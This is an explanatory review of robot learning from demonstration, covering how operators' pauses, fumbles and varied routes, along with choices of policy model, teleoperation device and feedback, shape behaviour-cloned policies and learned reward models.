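# How demonstration quality and collection method bias learned rewards and policies

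## How recordings of people become policies and rewards

Learning from demonstration is a way of training robots in which a person makes the robot do a task while a computer records its sensor readings and movements. Engineers then fit a model to the recordings, so they don't have to specify how the arm should move for every object and setting. The model is usually a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot observes to its next action or actions. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes behaviour cloning as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

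People who give demonstrations hesitate, miss their grip, have habits, and rarely do a job the same way twice. The recordings capture all of this along with the skill, and the robot's movements can reproduce it. A *reward model*, a learned function that scores how well the robot is doing, can also reflect it, since engineers often fit reward models to similar recordings.

### What a recording holds

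A *demonstration* is one recorded episode of a person making a robot do a task, stored as observations and actions over time. The person controlling the robot is the *operator*. *Teleoperation* is controlling a robot through a device, such as a VR controller, a 3D mouse (a knob that the hand pushes and twists) or a second robot arm. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) notes that most demonstration data comes from teleoperation, and that how intuitive the controls are affects the speed of collection and the quality of the result.

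*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. Fifty operators at 13 institutions steered identical robot arms with VR hand controllers. For each episode, the system stored three synchronised camera streams, readings of the robot's own state and the commands it received, at 15 commands a second. It also stored an operator ID and the operator's own mark of whether the attempt had succeeded. The 76,000 successful episodes total 350 hours, so the average episode lasts about 17 seconds, or 250 steps. The team also released roughly 16,000 failed attempts, which are not included in that count. Crowd workers wrote the final instructions (such as "put the cup on the shelf") afterwards, and the files don't record why the operators moved as they did.

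In a task demonstration, the operator has an assigned task and usually puts the objects back before the next attempt. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, proposed using *play data* instead, which are recordings of operators handling objects freely with no assigned task. In one episode from *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), an operator rolls a block to the right, opens and closes a drawer, rolls the block back, slides a door and presses a button. Play data takes little work to collect because nobody has to cut the recording into tasks, label it or reset the scene. To train on it, Lynch and colleagues take a random window of the recording, treat the last observation in the window as the goal, and treat the actions before it as the right way to reach that goal. This is a problem because there are usually several right ways. An operator who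 wants a ball in a cup may place it, toss it or bounce it in.

A *pooled dataset* is a training set made from recordings by many operators, robots or laboratories. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one format, with over a million episodes on 22 types of robot. For training, they represented every action as seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. But they did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers stand for positions on some robots and velocities on others, so the same seven numbers can produce very different motions. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, find the collection hard to use because its quality varies widely. Their own dataset uses one type of two-armed robot and has 134,806 episodes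 of 195 tasks, with an anonymous ID for each operator. Other groups still pool data. The training set in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) combines nine open datasets with over 11,000 hours of demonstrations, some of them from simulation.

### A cup, a shelf and a bottle

Suppose an operator in a VR headset has to pick up a cup from a counter and place it on a shelf beside a bottle. The operator and a colleague each record fifty attempts. Nearly all the attempts end with the cup on the shelf, but the hundred recordings differ widely.

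Some of the behaviour is *suboptimal*, meaning worse than the task allows. The operator may move slowly, close the gripper beside the handle and have to try again, or stop for two seconds with the cup in mid-air. The equipment is often the cause. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which has more than 200,000 hours of collection experience, describes in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) what happens when the video lags behind the robot. The operator notices an overshoot late, waits for the picture to catch up, and then moves back. The grasp succeeds, but the recording includes the overshoot, the pause and the correction.

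Behaviour is *inconsistent* when it contains different actions in situations that look the same to the policy. For example, the camera images may be identical when two operators bring a cup close to the shelf, but one carries straight on and the other stops to check the clearance. An operator may act for a good reason that the recording doesn't capture, such as a view the robot's camera lacks. The Maniformer team describes an operator who closes the gripper based on a side view, while the data contain only a blocked front view, so the gripper seems to close for no reason. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that people may also act on what they did earlier in the episode, or on the quirks of the control device they are holding.

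Behaviour is *multimodal* when it includes several distinct, workable ways of acting in the same situation. One operator moves the cup past the left side of the bottle and the other moves it past the right, and neither has made a mistake.

The terms "suboptimal", "inconsistent" and "multimodal" overlap. Going left in one recording and right in the next is both inconsistent and multimodal, because the same image is paired with two different actions. An operator who always sets the cup down halfway to get a better grip is consistent but suboptimal. Researchers also define the terms differently. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, count multimodality as a source of suboptimality, along with pauses, since either can make the operator's actions harder for a model to fit. Separating multimodality from suboptimality still seems useful, because someone cleaning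 the dataset might want to delete the fumbles but would have no obvious reason to delete the left-hand route.

### What behaviour cloning rewards

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the operator's recorded actions. Let $s$ be the situation the robot observes, $a$ the action the operator took in it, and $D$ the set of all such recorded pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives each possible action a probability. Belkhale and colleagues write the standard loss as

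$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Training reduces $L$ by making the recorded actions more probable. An action may be one command or a chunk of several that the robot carries out in a row. *Vision-language-action models* use the same idea. They are large policies, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that take images and instructions and output robot actions. Many recent systems replace this loss with a related one, such as flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action like the operator's.

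The formula has no term for whether the cup reached the shelf. Take the moment just before the shelf, and suppose the operators stopped there in 30 of the 100 recordings and carried on in 70. If the policy gives probability $p$ to stopping, its average loss at that point is $-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. So the best policy by this measure stops three times in ten. A policy that never stopped might do the job faster, and its loss would be infinite. Behaviour cloning rewards agreement with the operator, pauses included. (A policy that can output only one action per situation has a further problem, since the average of left and right leads into the bottle.)

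*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the fault to the training data. The argument for the loss assumes a dataset of the actions the operator intended, but engineers have only the actions the operator took, so they use those. Better imitation does not fix this. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, people overshoot and hesitate when their controls are coarse, and a learner that copied them perfectly would overshoot and hesitate too.

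The way to find out whether a trained policy succeeds at a task is to run it. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. The loss on recordings held back from training cannot replace rollouts, because those recordings contain the same operators' errors and styles, and predicting them lowers the loss. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends rollouts of the full task alongside the loss.

### How small errors grow

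Even with flawless demonstrations, a policy that imitates well can still fail at the task. The loss measures errors only in the situations that the operators recorded, but the policy's own actions determine which situations the robot encounters next. If the policy moves the cup a centimetre too close to the bottle and the next image resembles nothing in the hundred recordings, the next action is likely to be worse and take the cup further off course, a problem called *compounding error*.

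Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage from a policy's errors that grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of the square. In it, the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of a task of $H$ steps and never recovers after its first error. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils that step and all later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. Summed over $t$, this comes to about $\epsilon H^2/2$ spoiled steps when errors are rare. With 250 steps, the length of an average DROID episode, and one error per thousand steps, the exact sum is about 29 spoiled steps, compared with 0.25 if each error spoiled only its own step. For a task twice as long, the sum is about 107.

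That calculation is too pessimistic for an arm that can recover from a slip. However, errors may also grow faster than it suggests. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the operator is smooth and entirely consistent and the physical system settles down by itself after a disturbance. The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation with at most some fixed noise added. Policies that commit to chunks of actions can avoid this growth, and so can plain behaviour cloning if the demonstrations spread out enough around the operator's usual path.

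This makes it harder to say what good data is. Park and Levine suggest that human demonstrations typically cover a very narrow range of situations. A hundred neat transfers of the cup contain no information about what to do once it has drifted towards the bottle, whereas a clumsy one, where the operator nearly hits the bottle and steers away, does. Belkhale and colleagues therefore define a dataset's quality by how well a policy trained on it stays in the situations the operator would visit. Their bound on the drift weights each mismatch between policy and operator in proportion to the time remaining, so a bad reach for the cup adds more to the bound than an equally bad release. They also warn against widening the range of situations if doing so makes the actions harder to predict.

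### Kinds of reward model

Engineers use a reward model's scores to train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things and learns to do more of what scores well. They also use the scores to compare rollouts and to choose which recordings to train on, so a bias in the reward model can in turn bias the training data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what each one estimates, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. Sorting them by what they learned from is more useful for tracing operators' habits.

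Engineers can infer a reward from people's choices. They treat an operator's actions, or someone's preference between two recordings, as evidence of what that person wanted, and look for a reward that would make those choices sensible. If two operators moving a cup both kept it far from a bottle, the inferred reward may penalise closeness to the bottle, even if they kept the cup away only because they could not see well.

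A *progress model* estimates how much of a task is complete. People rarely label progress in recordings by hand, and a common substitute is elapsed time. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods assume later moments of a successful demonstration are closer to completion. In the simplest version, the label five seconds into a 20-second recording is 0.25. If the operator then waits for five seconds, the label rises to 0.5 even though the cup hasn't moved.

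A *value function* estimates future reward, or time left until success, from the present situation. Like a progress model, it may output a single number, but Liang and colleagues put the two in separate families. Progress has a scale fixed by the task, while value depends on how the execution continues. With the cup halfway to the shelf, a fast operator might need three more seconds and a hesitant one ten. Value functions also give the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the average action taken in the same situation. The advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of situation $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in it. If the average comes from slow operators, an ordinary action can have a high advantage.

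The remaining kind is a success classifier. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers teleoperated the robot and clicked a button on the 3D mouse when it had completed the task. They labelled those images 1 and the rest 0, and trained a network to tell them apart. *PAKT* (2026) similarly gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. These labels don't depend on the cup's route to the shelf, so a pause along the way should do little harm. Missing examples of failure are a bigger worry. Liang and colleagues observe that such a model can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover, and two careful operators may never have left the cup half over the edge.

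### Five views and three disputes

Researchers hold five main views on what to do about recordings like these. The first is to accept the variety and build policies that can represent it. The second is to collect better data, with better devices, displays and instructions. The third is *filtering*, which means removing poor demonstrations, or parts of them, before training. The fourth is to keep everything and mark its quality, either by *weighting*, where some data count more in the training loss, or by *quality conditioning*, where engineers train the policy with a label for each recording's quality, then give it the best label at run time. The fifth is that the learner should infer what the operator wanted, treating the recorded actions as imperfect evidence. The choice among them depends largely on three empirical disputes: whether reward models learn operators' habits, whether the benefits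 of filtering outweigh its drawbacks, and what happens to a policy when its training data come from many laboratories.

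## The case for policies that can represent varied behaviour

The first view attributes much of the robot's failure to the policy. On this account, the hundred recordings of the cup are mostly fine, but the model engineers trained on them is too simple to represent two routes round a bottle or to detect that the arm has been standing still. If so, a better model should help more than a cleaner dataset. Several research groups have tested this by keeping the demonstrations fixed and changing only the policy.

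### Averages and pauses

Write the steering command at the bottle as −1 for left and +1 for right, and suppose that half of the recordings go each way. Many simple policies output one action and train on squared error, the squared distance between that output and the recorded action. If the output is $c$, the average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c+1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2 = c^2+1$$

which is smallest at $c=0$, straight into the bottle. The error there is 1. A policy that always steers left, and so never hits anything, has an error of 2. Recording more demonstrations doesn't help as long as they keep splitting evenly. Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, show this with 200 demonstrations of a point travelling round a block. They also point out where squared error comes from. It is what the usual likelihood loss turns into if the engineer assumes that actions scatter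 in a bell curve around a single centre, so the policy is committed to one way of doing the task before it has seen any data.

Pauses cause a different failure. Suppose that at some point above the counter, three of every four recorded actions are "stay still", because the operators stopped to look, and the fourth is "move on". A policy without memory receives only the current image. If it picks the most likely action, it stays still, receives the same image again, and so never moves. A policy that drew actions at random in the recorded proportions would move on at the fourth step, on average, and one trained on squared error would move forward at a quarter of the speed. The operators did not get stuck, because they knew how long they had been waiting.

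### Giving the policy more than one answer

A modest remedy for averaging is to let the policy output several bell curves, each with a weight:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\,\mu_i(s),\,\sigma_i^2(s)\big)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the centre of a curve, $\sigma_i$ its width and $w_i$ its weight. Two narrow curves centred on −1 and +1, each with weight one half, describe the cup recordings well, and an action drawn from them almost never lands in the middle. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed this mixture output from one of their policies, its success on data from several operators fell sharply, by a relative 58% on a two-arm task.

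Memory is the obvious remedy for pauses. A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step, so it can learn that the arm usually moves on after two seconds of waiting. But memory also brings a risk of causal confusion, where a policy relies on something that predicts the operator's action without causing it. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) mention this risk in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. In a smooth recording, the previous action nearly always predicts the next one well, so a policy can reach a low loss by continuing whatever the arm was doing, including standing still.

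Shafiullah's team combined memory with a different way of separating the routes. Their method groups the recorded actions into $k$ clusters and represents each action as a cluster number plus a small offset from that cluster's centre. A transformer takes the last few observations and predicts a probability and an offset for every cluster. Each training example adjusts the offset only for the cluster containing the operator's action, so recordings that go left can't pull the right-hand action towards the middle. At run time, the policy samples a cluster according to the probabilities and adds the predicted offset to its centre.

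In a simulated task where a robot pushes two blocks into two squares in any order, this policy placed both blocks in 71% of attempts, and none of the six other methods did so in any attempt. In a driving simulator, half the demonstrations went left round a building and half went right. Plain regression went right in 98% of its attempts and never went left, while the new policy went left in 34% and right in 64%.

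A policy that draws a new cluster at every step may choose left now and right a moment later. Action chunks avoid this because the policy carries out several actions before it decides again. Zhao's team used chunks partly to reduce compounding error, since fewer decisions give the policy fewer chances to drift, and partly to deal with pauses. At 15 commands a second, a two-second pause is 30 commands. A 45-command chunk that starts anywhere inside the pause must therefore end with at least a second of movement, so the robot can't stay paused indefinitely. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, their two-armed robot learned to slot in a battery and open a small sauce cup with 80–90% success.

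Their policy also has a "style" variable, which captures the differences between recordings during training. The team sets it to zero at run time, so the robot acts in a single style. The variable keeps the operators' differences from blurring that style.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) went further towards representing all the behaviour in the data. To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to a recorded sequence of actions and teach a network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean sequence remains. Ten rounds of noise removal took about a tenth of a second on the team's hardware. Because different starting noise can produce different sequences, some sequences should take the robot past the bottle on the left and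 others on the right, and engineers don't have to set the number of routes in advance.

Flow policies work similarly. Engineers mix a recorded action $a$ with noise $z$ to form $x_t = ta+(1-t)z$, where $t$ is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the direction $a-z$ from $x_t$. The trained policy starts at $z$ and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches an action.

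Chi's team reported that their diffusion policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks. In their most telling test, a real arm had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move out of the way. They left the pauses in the training data because the task needed them. The diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, against 20% for the best version of a recurrent policy with a mixture output. The recurrent policy got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 trials, even though it had memory and a way to represent several actions. Committing to a chunk of several actions at a time seems to matter here, but it slows the robot's reactions. On most tasks, the team found it best to carry out eight steps before deciding again.

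### Making play data usable

Play data is the hardest for a policy to represent, because it contains many different actions from the same starting point. Relabelling the end of each window as the goal removes part of the conflict, because opening a drawer and pressing a button then count as actions toward different goals. Operators can still reach the same goal in different ways, so Lynch and colleagues added a *latent plan*, a short list of numbers that represents how the operator reached the goal. Nobody labels these plans by hand.

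Three networks train together. A recognition network reads the whole window and outputs a distribution $q$ over plans. A proposal network sees only the first and last observations and outputs its own distribution $p$. The policy receives the current observation, the goal and a plan drawn from $q$, and learns to reproduce the operator's actions. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

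where the KL term measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. Since the plan already carries the information that the operator went left, the policy no longer has to average over left and right. At run time there is no finished window to read, so the proposal network suggests a plan, and the robot follows it for about a second before drawing another.

The team tested this on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, three buttons and a block. A single policy trained on play succeeded in 85.5% of attempts across 18 tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each trained on 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. When trained on only 30 minutes of play, a third as long as the expert recordings, the play policy still reached 71.8%. Adding the latent plan to goal relabelling raised success by up to 50 percentage points on individual tasks.

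These recordings included misses and inefficient movements, and Lynch's team thinks the misses helped. Their policy tried again after failing, which the expert-trained policies did not do. In one example, it closed the sliding door on its third attempt. Play includes recoveries, such as picking up a dropped block, that someone assembling expert demonstrations would discard. However, training and testing used the same simulated desk, and the success rates above come from policies that received exact object positions instead of images. The method also assumes that the operator doesn't spend the whole session on one object.

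### The robomimic comparison

In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues tested the question more directly with robomimic, a benchmark that researchers still use. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations for each of several simulated tasks. For most of the tasks, a second collection of 300 demonstrations came from six operators, who recorded 50 each. Two of the six were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). In the Lift task a robot arm picks up a cube, in Can it moves a drink can between bins, in Square it fits a square nut over a rod, and in Transport two arms pass a hammer between them.

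The team compared plain behaviour cloning with a recurrent version that has memory and a mixture output. They also tried *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from fixed recordings with rewards attached, without letting the robot practise. In this study, the reward marked only whether the task was complete. They tested several methods, including batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which are both common. Both estimate the value of actions and favour the better ones, so they ought to suit recordings of uneven quality.

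| Task and source of data | Plain cloning | Recurrent cloning | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, one expert | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Lift, six operators | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.7% |
| Can, one expert | 95.3% | 100.0% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Can, six operators | 86.0% | 100.0% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Square, one expert | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Square, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
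| Transport, one expert | 17.3% | 71.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Transport, six operators | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

On Square, plain cloning's success rate fell 26 points when the demonstrations came from six operators instead of one expert, while the recurrent policy's fell 6, even though the six operators supplied 50% more demonstrations. This is about the best available evidence for attributing the drop to the model. However, these policies received exact object positions. With camera images, the recurrent policy fell from 72.0% to 42.0% on Transport when the data came from six operators, so a stronger model did not prevent the drop there. The scores are also optimistically biased, because the team tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. Choosing by the loss on held-out demonstrations instead would have reduced the success rate by at least 10%, and sometimes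 to zero.

Mandlekar's team then split the operators by skill. On Square, plain cloning reached a 58.7% success rate with 100 demonstrations from the "better" pair, and the recurrent policy reached 66.0%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the "worse" pair lowered plain cloning to 46.7% but raised the recurrent policy to 73.3%. It is therefore hard to call the added demonstrations good or bad without specifying which policy is trained on them.

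Having more data may explain much of the recurrent policy's gain. Adding 100 "okay" demonstrations instead brought it to 74.0%, nearly the same. But it reached 84.0% when all 200 demonstrations came from the single expert, so about ten points depended on who gave the demonstrations. The expert's demonstrations were both more skilled and more uniform than a mixture of two groups, and the experiment can't separate those two advantages.

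The offline reinforcement learning results surprised the researchers. On data recorded from partly trained robot policies, BCQ beat both kinds of cloning, with a 91.3% success rate on Lift against 65.3% for plain cloning and 70.7% for recurrent cloning. On human data, it did much worse than cloning. The researchers then made the problem as easy as they could. One operator recorded one success and one failure from each of 100 starting positions, and in each failure the can flew out of the bin. BCQ still reached only 44.7% and CQL 6.0%, while recurrent cloning reached 70.0% without information about which recordings were failures. A third method, which combines memory with learned values, did slightly better at 75.3%. Later systems have had more success with learned values.

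### Do diffusion policies keep several routes?

Researchers have usually explained the success of diffusion and flow policies by their ability to represent several *modes*, or distinct ways of acting. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks and mostly rejected it. Earlier comparisons had often given diffusion and flow policies a newer network than the regression policy. When Pan's team used the same network for both, flow policies beat regression policies by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, and those tasks required high precision rather than multiple modes.

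One study looked directly for separate modes by drawing many actions from a flow policy in situations where two choices were equally good. The actions formed a single cluster each time. The study also had the robot carry out the average of 64 drawn actions, which should fail badly if some go left and others right. Success fell from 97% to 95% on a T-block task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

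In another experiment, Pan's team replaced the human recordings with ones made by a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow's success rate fell from 78% to 72%, while regression's rose from 58% to 64%. The team stresses that a gap remained, so human variety can't be the whole reason for it. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety could explain a good part of the original gap, at least on that task.

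The team instead attributed the advantage to computing the action in more than one step and adding noise during training. They built a policy that makes a first guess and then corrects it once. For the second step, the network trains on recorded actions blended with a little noise. The finished policy gives exactly one action per observation, and it did about as well as a flow policy. The team found that both kinds of policy stayed closer to plausible operator actions when the robot drifted into unfamiliar situations, but has no explanation for this.

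Pan's team suggests that a policy with one answer per image can avoid the bottle because the recordings rarely contain a true conflict. Among a hundred recordings, no two images at the bottle are identical. The cup sits a few millimetres further over, or the light has changed, and a large network can learn "left" for one image and "right" for the next. On a simulated kitchen task, regression policies completed the chores in as many different orders as flow policies did, because small differences in the situation led to different orders. The averaging example is mathematically correct, but it describes a small network, or a dataset large enough for the same situation to come up many times.

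Two groups have since asked whether diffusion policies can keep several modes when the training data is guaranteed to contain them, and their diagnoses differ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started a T-block exactly half a turn from its target, so that turning it either way worked equally well, and paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. Each of the ten policies they trained still favoured one direction, taking it in 97.6% of rollouts on average. The favoured direction varied between training runs. Chi's team had reported a policy that used both sides about equally in a similar task, so the result may depend on details of training.

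Zhang's team computed an ideal denoiser directly from the recordings, and it produced both directions about equally often, so a lack of data can't fully explain the result in that experiment. They blame the way training pairs actions with noise at random. With enough noise added, a left-hand sequence looks much like a right-hand one, and the network's best prediction lies between them, which is the same averaging problem the model was supposed to solve. Their remedy matches each action sequence in a batch with noise that resembles it, which keeps the two routes distinct. In three simulated tasks with two modes, the neglected mode became 6 to 14.6 times as common, with little loss in success rate.

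Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) emphasise data collection in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. A normal dataset holds one action for each observation, and a large network trained for long enough memorises it. In an artificial problem with four valid answers and 1,000 training examples, a policy that saw one answer per observation reproduced only that answer. A policy trained on 100 answers for each of ten observations gave all four about equally often. The difference disappeared at 100,000 examples, and it is still unknown whether the largest robot datasets are past that point.

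In a simulated truck-unloading task, the team then returned repeatedly to each moment to record ten actions there. A planning program acted as the operator, and collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing as the ordinary method. A person could do the same in a simulator that resets between attempts. On a real robot, someone would have to put the cup back in exactly the same place ten times.

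Both groups argue for representing several routes, even if one good route is enough, because the favoured route may be blocked or another program may need several suggestions to choose from. *MARS Policy* (2026) keeps the randomness only for moments when there is a real choice, since most of a task offers none. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) tested a basic diffusion policy for driving that could produce conflicting left and right turns but drove inconsistently, so the researchers added an ordinary regression target during training.

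### Mistakes at the operators' rate

A harder problem for this view is that better models also reproduce the operators' mistakes more accurately. The training loss rewards agreement with the operators whatever they did, so a model good enough to keep the right-hand route round the bottle will also keep the missed grasps, about as often as the operators made them. Having the policy always take its most likely action removes rare mistakes, but it also removes rare good choices and leaves any habit that most operators share. Predicting actions in chunks gets the robot out of a two-second pause, but it can also reproduce the pause in full.

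Results with stronger models fit this worry but don't prove it. Chi's team ran diffusion policies on the robomimic data. With exact object positions, their best result on Square fell only from 100% with the expert's data to 97% with the six operators'. On Transport, the same type of policy fell from 94% to 68%, again despite the extra demonstrations. Some of that loss could come from differences in strategy that the policy failed to represent rather than mistakes it copied. Even so, the source of the data still matters with a more expressive model, and a large pretrained policy can still gain from curation.

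A policy that can represent varied behaviour is most useful when there is a way to choose among the actions it proposes. In the truck-unloading task, Chia's team had each policy propose ten actions, tried them in a simulator, and carried out the best. The policy trained on several actions per observation gained far more from this than the ordinary policy, whose ten proposals were nearly alike. A robot holding a real cup cannot try each action first, so it would need a learned reward or value function to distinguish a workable detour from a mistake.

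## The case for better collection: devices, displays and instructions

The second view holds that a dataset's quality depends mostly on the conditions under which people record it. Better controls, displays and instructions could prevent many of the pauses and odd movements in the cup recordings. The model would then have fewer mistakes to distinguish from workable detours, and engineers would have less to clean up or train around later.

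### From intention to recorded action

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, express the problem as a formula:

$$(s,a)\sim\phi_x\big(\pi_{\mathcal H}(s),\,\rho\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathcal H}$ is the operator's internal policy, meaning what the operator wants the arm to do in situation $s$. The dynamics, $\rho$, describe how the arm and the objects respond to a command. The distortion that device $x$ introduces between the intention and the recorded action $a$ is $\phi_x$. For example, a joystick makes straight lines easy, so people using one record more straight lines than they would draw freehand. The dynamics matter because a device that works well in free space may distort badly once an object pushes back. Li's team uses the formula to frame a comparison of devices and doesn't estimate $\phi_x$, which would be hard because a recording contains only the distorted action.

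The distortion is easiest to see in fast movements. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people control a robot arm with a VR controller and then with a 3D mouse. The VR controller passes on the hand's displacement, so a flick of the wrist becomes a sharp command. The 3D mouse converts a push into a smoothed velocity, which flattens the flick. Success rates did not differ significantly on two slow tasks, but participants managed to flip an object in a pan in 31.2% of attempts with the VR controller and in none with the 3D mouse. Everyone used the VR controller first, so tiredness may have slightly worsened the 3D mouse results, although practice should have improved them. The team did not train policies on these attempts.

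*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* measures how much of a distortion in the recordings carries over to the trained policy. The Maniformer team fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on recordings that contained detours. The resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. When 80% of the recordings had detours, the robot took 29% longer to carry out the task.

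Improving the controls can also make collection faster. In the same work, operators picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers had to move every part of the robot. It fell to 16.7 seconds when software positioned the waist and the operator's headset steered the base and head, because operators no longer had to stop one part of the robot to move another. The team also recommends keeping the total delay between the operator's movement and the robot's response below about 100 milliseconds, and warns that a smoothing filter that takes under a millisecond to compute can still add more than 200 milliseconds of lag.

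### Guiding the arm by hand

In *kinesthetic teaching*, an operator takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the task instead of using a remote control. Li and colleagues compared this method with a VR controller and a 3D mouse on three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing a hand-sanitiser pump. One person, new to all three devices, practised equally with each and then recorded 100 demonstrations per device and task, switching devices every ten. The team trained a diffusion policy on each set and tested it in 20 trials, half of them outside the range of situations in the training data. Using a single operator prevents differences in personal style from affecting the comparison, but that person may have been naturally better with one of the devices.

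Physical guidance produced the best policies on the drawer task, by a large margin, and on the glass task, where the policy succeeded in 70% of trials. It also gave the most consistent actions on both tasks, meaning that the operator acted similarly when the arm was in similar positions. Teleoperation covered a wider range of positions.

On the sanitiser pump, guidance did worse than teleoperation because of how the team turned guided movements into commands. The arm is passive while a person moves it, so the computer records a series of positions, $p^{\text{demo}}_t$, and no commands. To obtain commands, the team reset the scene and had the robot replay the movement, with the action at each moment set to

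$$a_t = p^{\text{demo}}_t - p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the arm's current position. This works in free space. At the pump, the operator's hand had supplied a force that the positions don't record, so the robot could stop short of the recorded position without dispensing anything. Without a force sensor, the team could only replay the movement again and add the shortfall from the first attempt to the commands. The second replay did press the pump, but the recorded actions were very jerky, and the policy learned from them.

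Twelve university students, half of them experienced in training robot policies, then tried all three devices. They needed less practice with physical guidance and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more tiring. Most said they would choose teleoperation to collect data on a large scale. Guidance is also slower, because every recording needs at least one replay.

To reduce the physical work, the researchers mixed a small number of guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. On the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success, compared with 70% for 100 guided ones. This suggests that a laboratory can get similar results with much less physical work, though a difference of one trial in 20 doesn't show that mixing is better than guidance. Across the drawer and glass tasks, the mixed policies did 20% better on average than policies trained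 on data from a single device.

The students in this study found the VR controller demanding, while 92% of Zhou's participants preferred it to the 3D mouse. The software may explain some of the disagreement, since Li's participants disliked having to keep resetting the controller's reference position to turn the gripper. If so, it is risky to generalize about VR from one laboratory's version of it.

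### Letting the operator feel contact

A person pressing a pump by hand feels it resist, but a person using an ordinary VR controller has to judge the force by eye. *Leveraging Haptic Feedback to Improve Data Quality and Quantity* (Cuan, Okamura and Khansari, 2022) describes an early real-robot test of whether feeling the force affects the trained policy. The controller vibrated in proportion to the contact force at the robot's wrist. Nine professional operators used the robot to open doors with latch handles, spending one day with vibration and one without. Their success rate was 9.5% higher with vibration.

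The team then trained policies on equal amounts of data from the two conditions. These policies received only camera images, so the vibration could affect them only by changing what the operators did. On doors that swing to the right, which the right-handed operators found easy, the policies succeeded 79% of the time with vibration data and 78% without. On doors that swing to the left, the policy trained with vibration data did 24% better. The average gain was 11%. The researchers saw this gain after they had already excluded three operators who didn't follow instructions and removed failed, overlong and mislabelled episodes.

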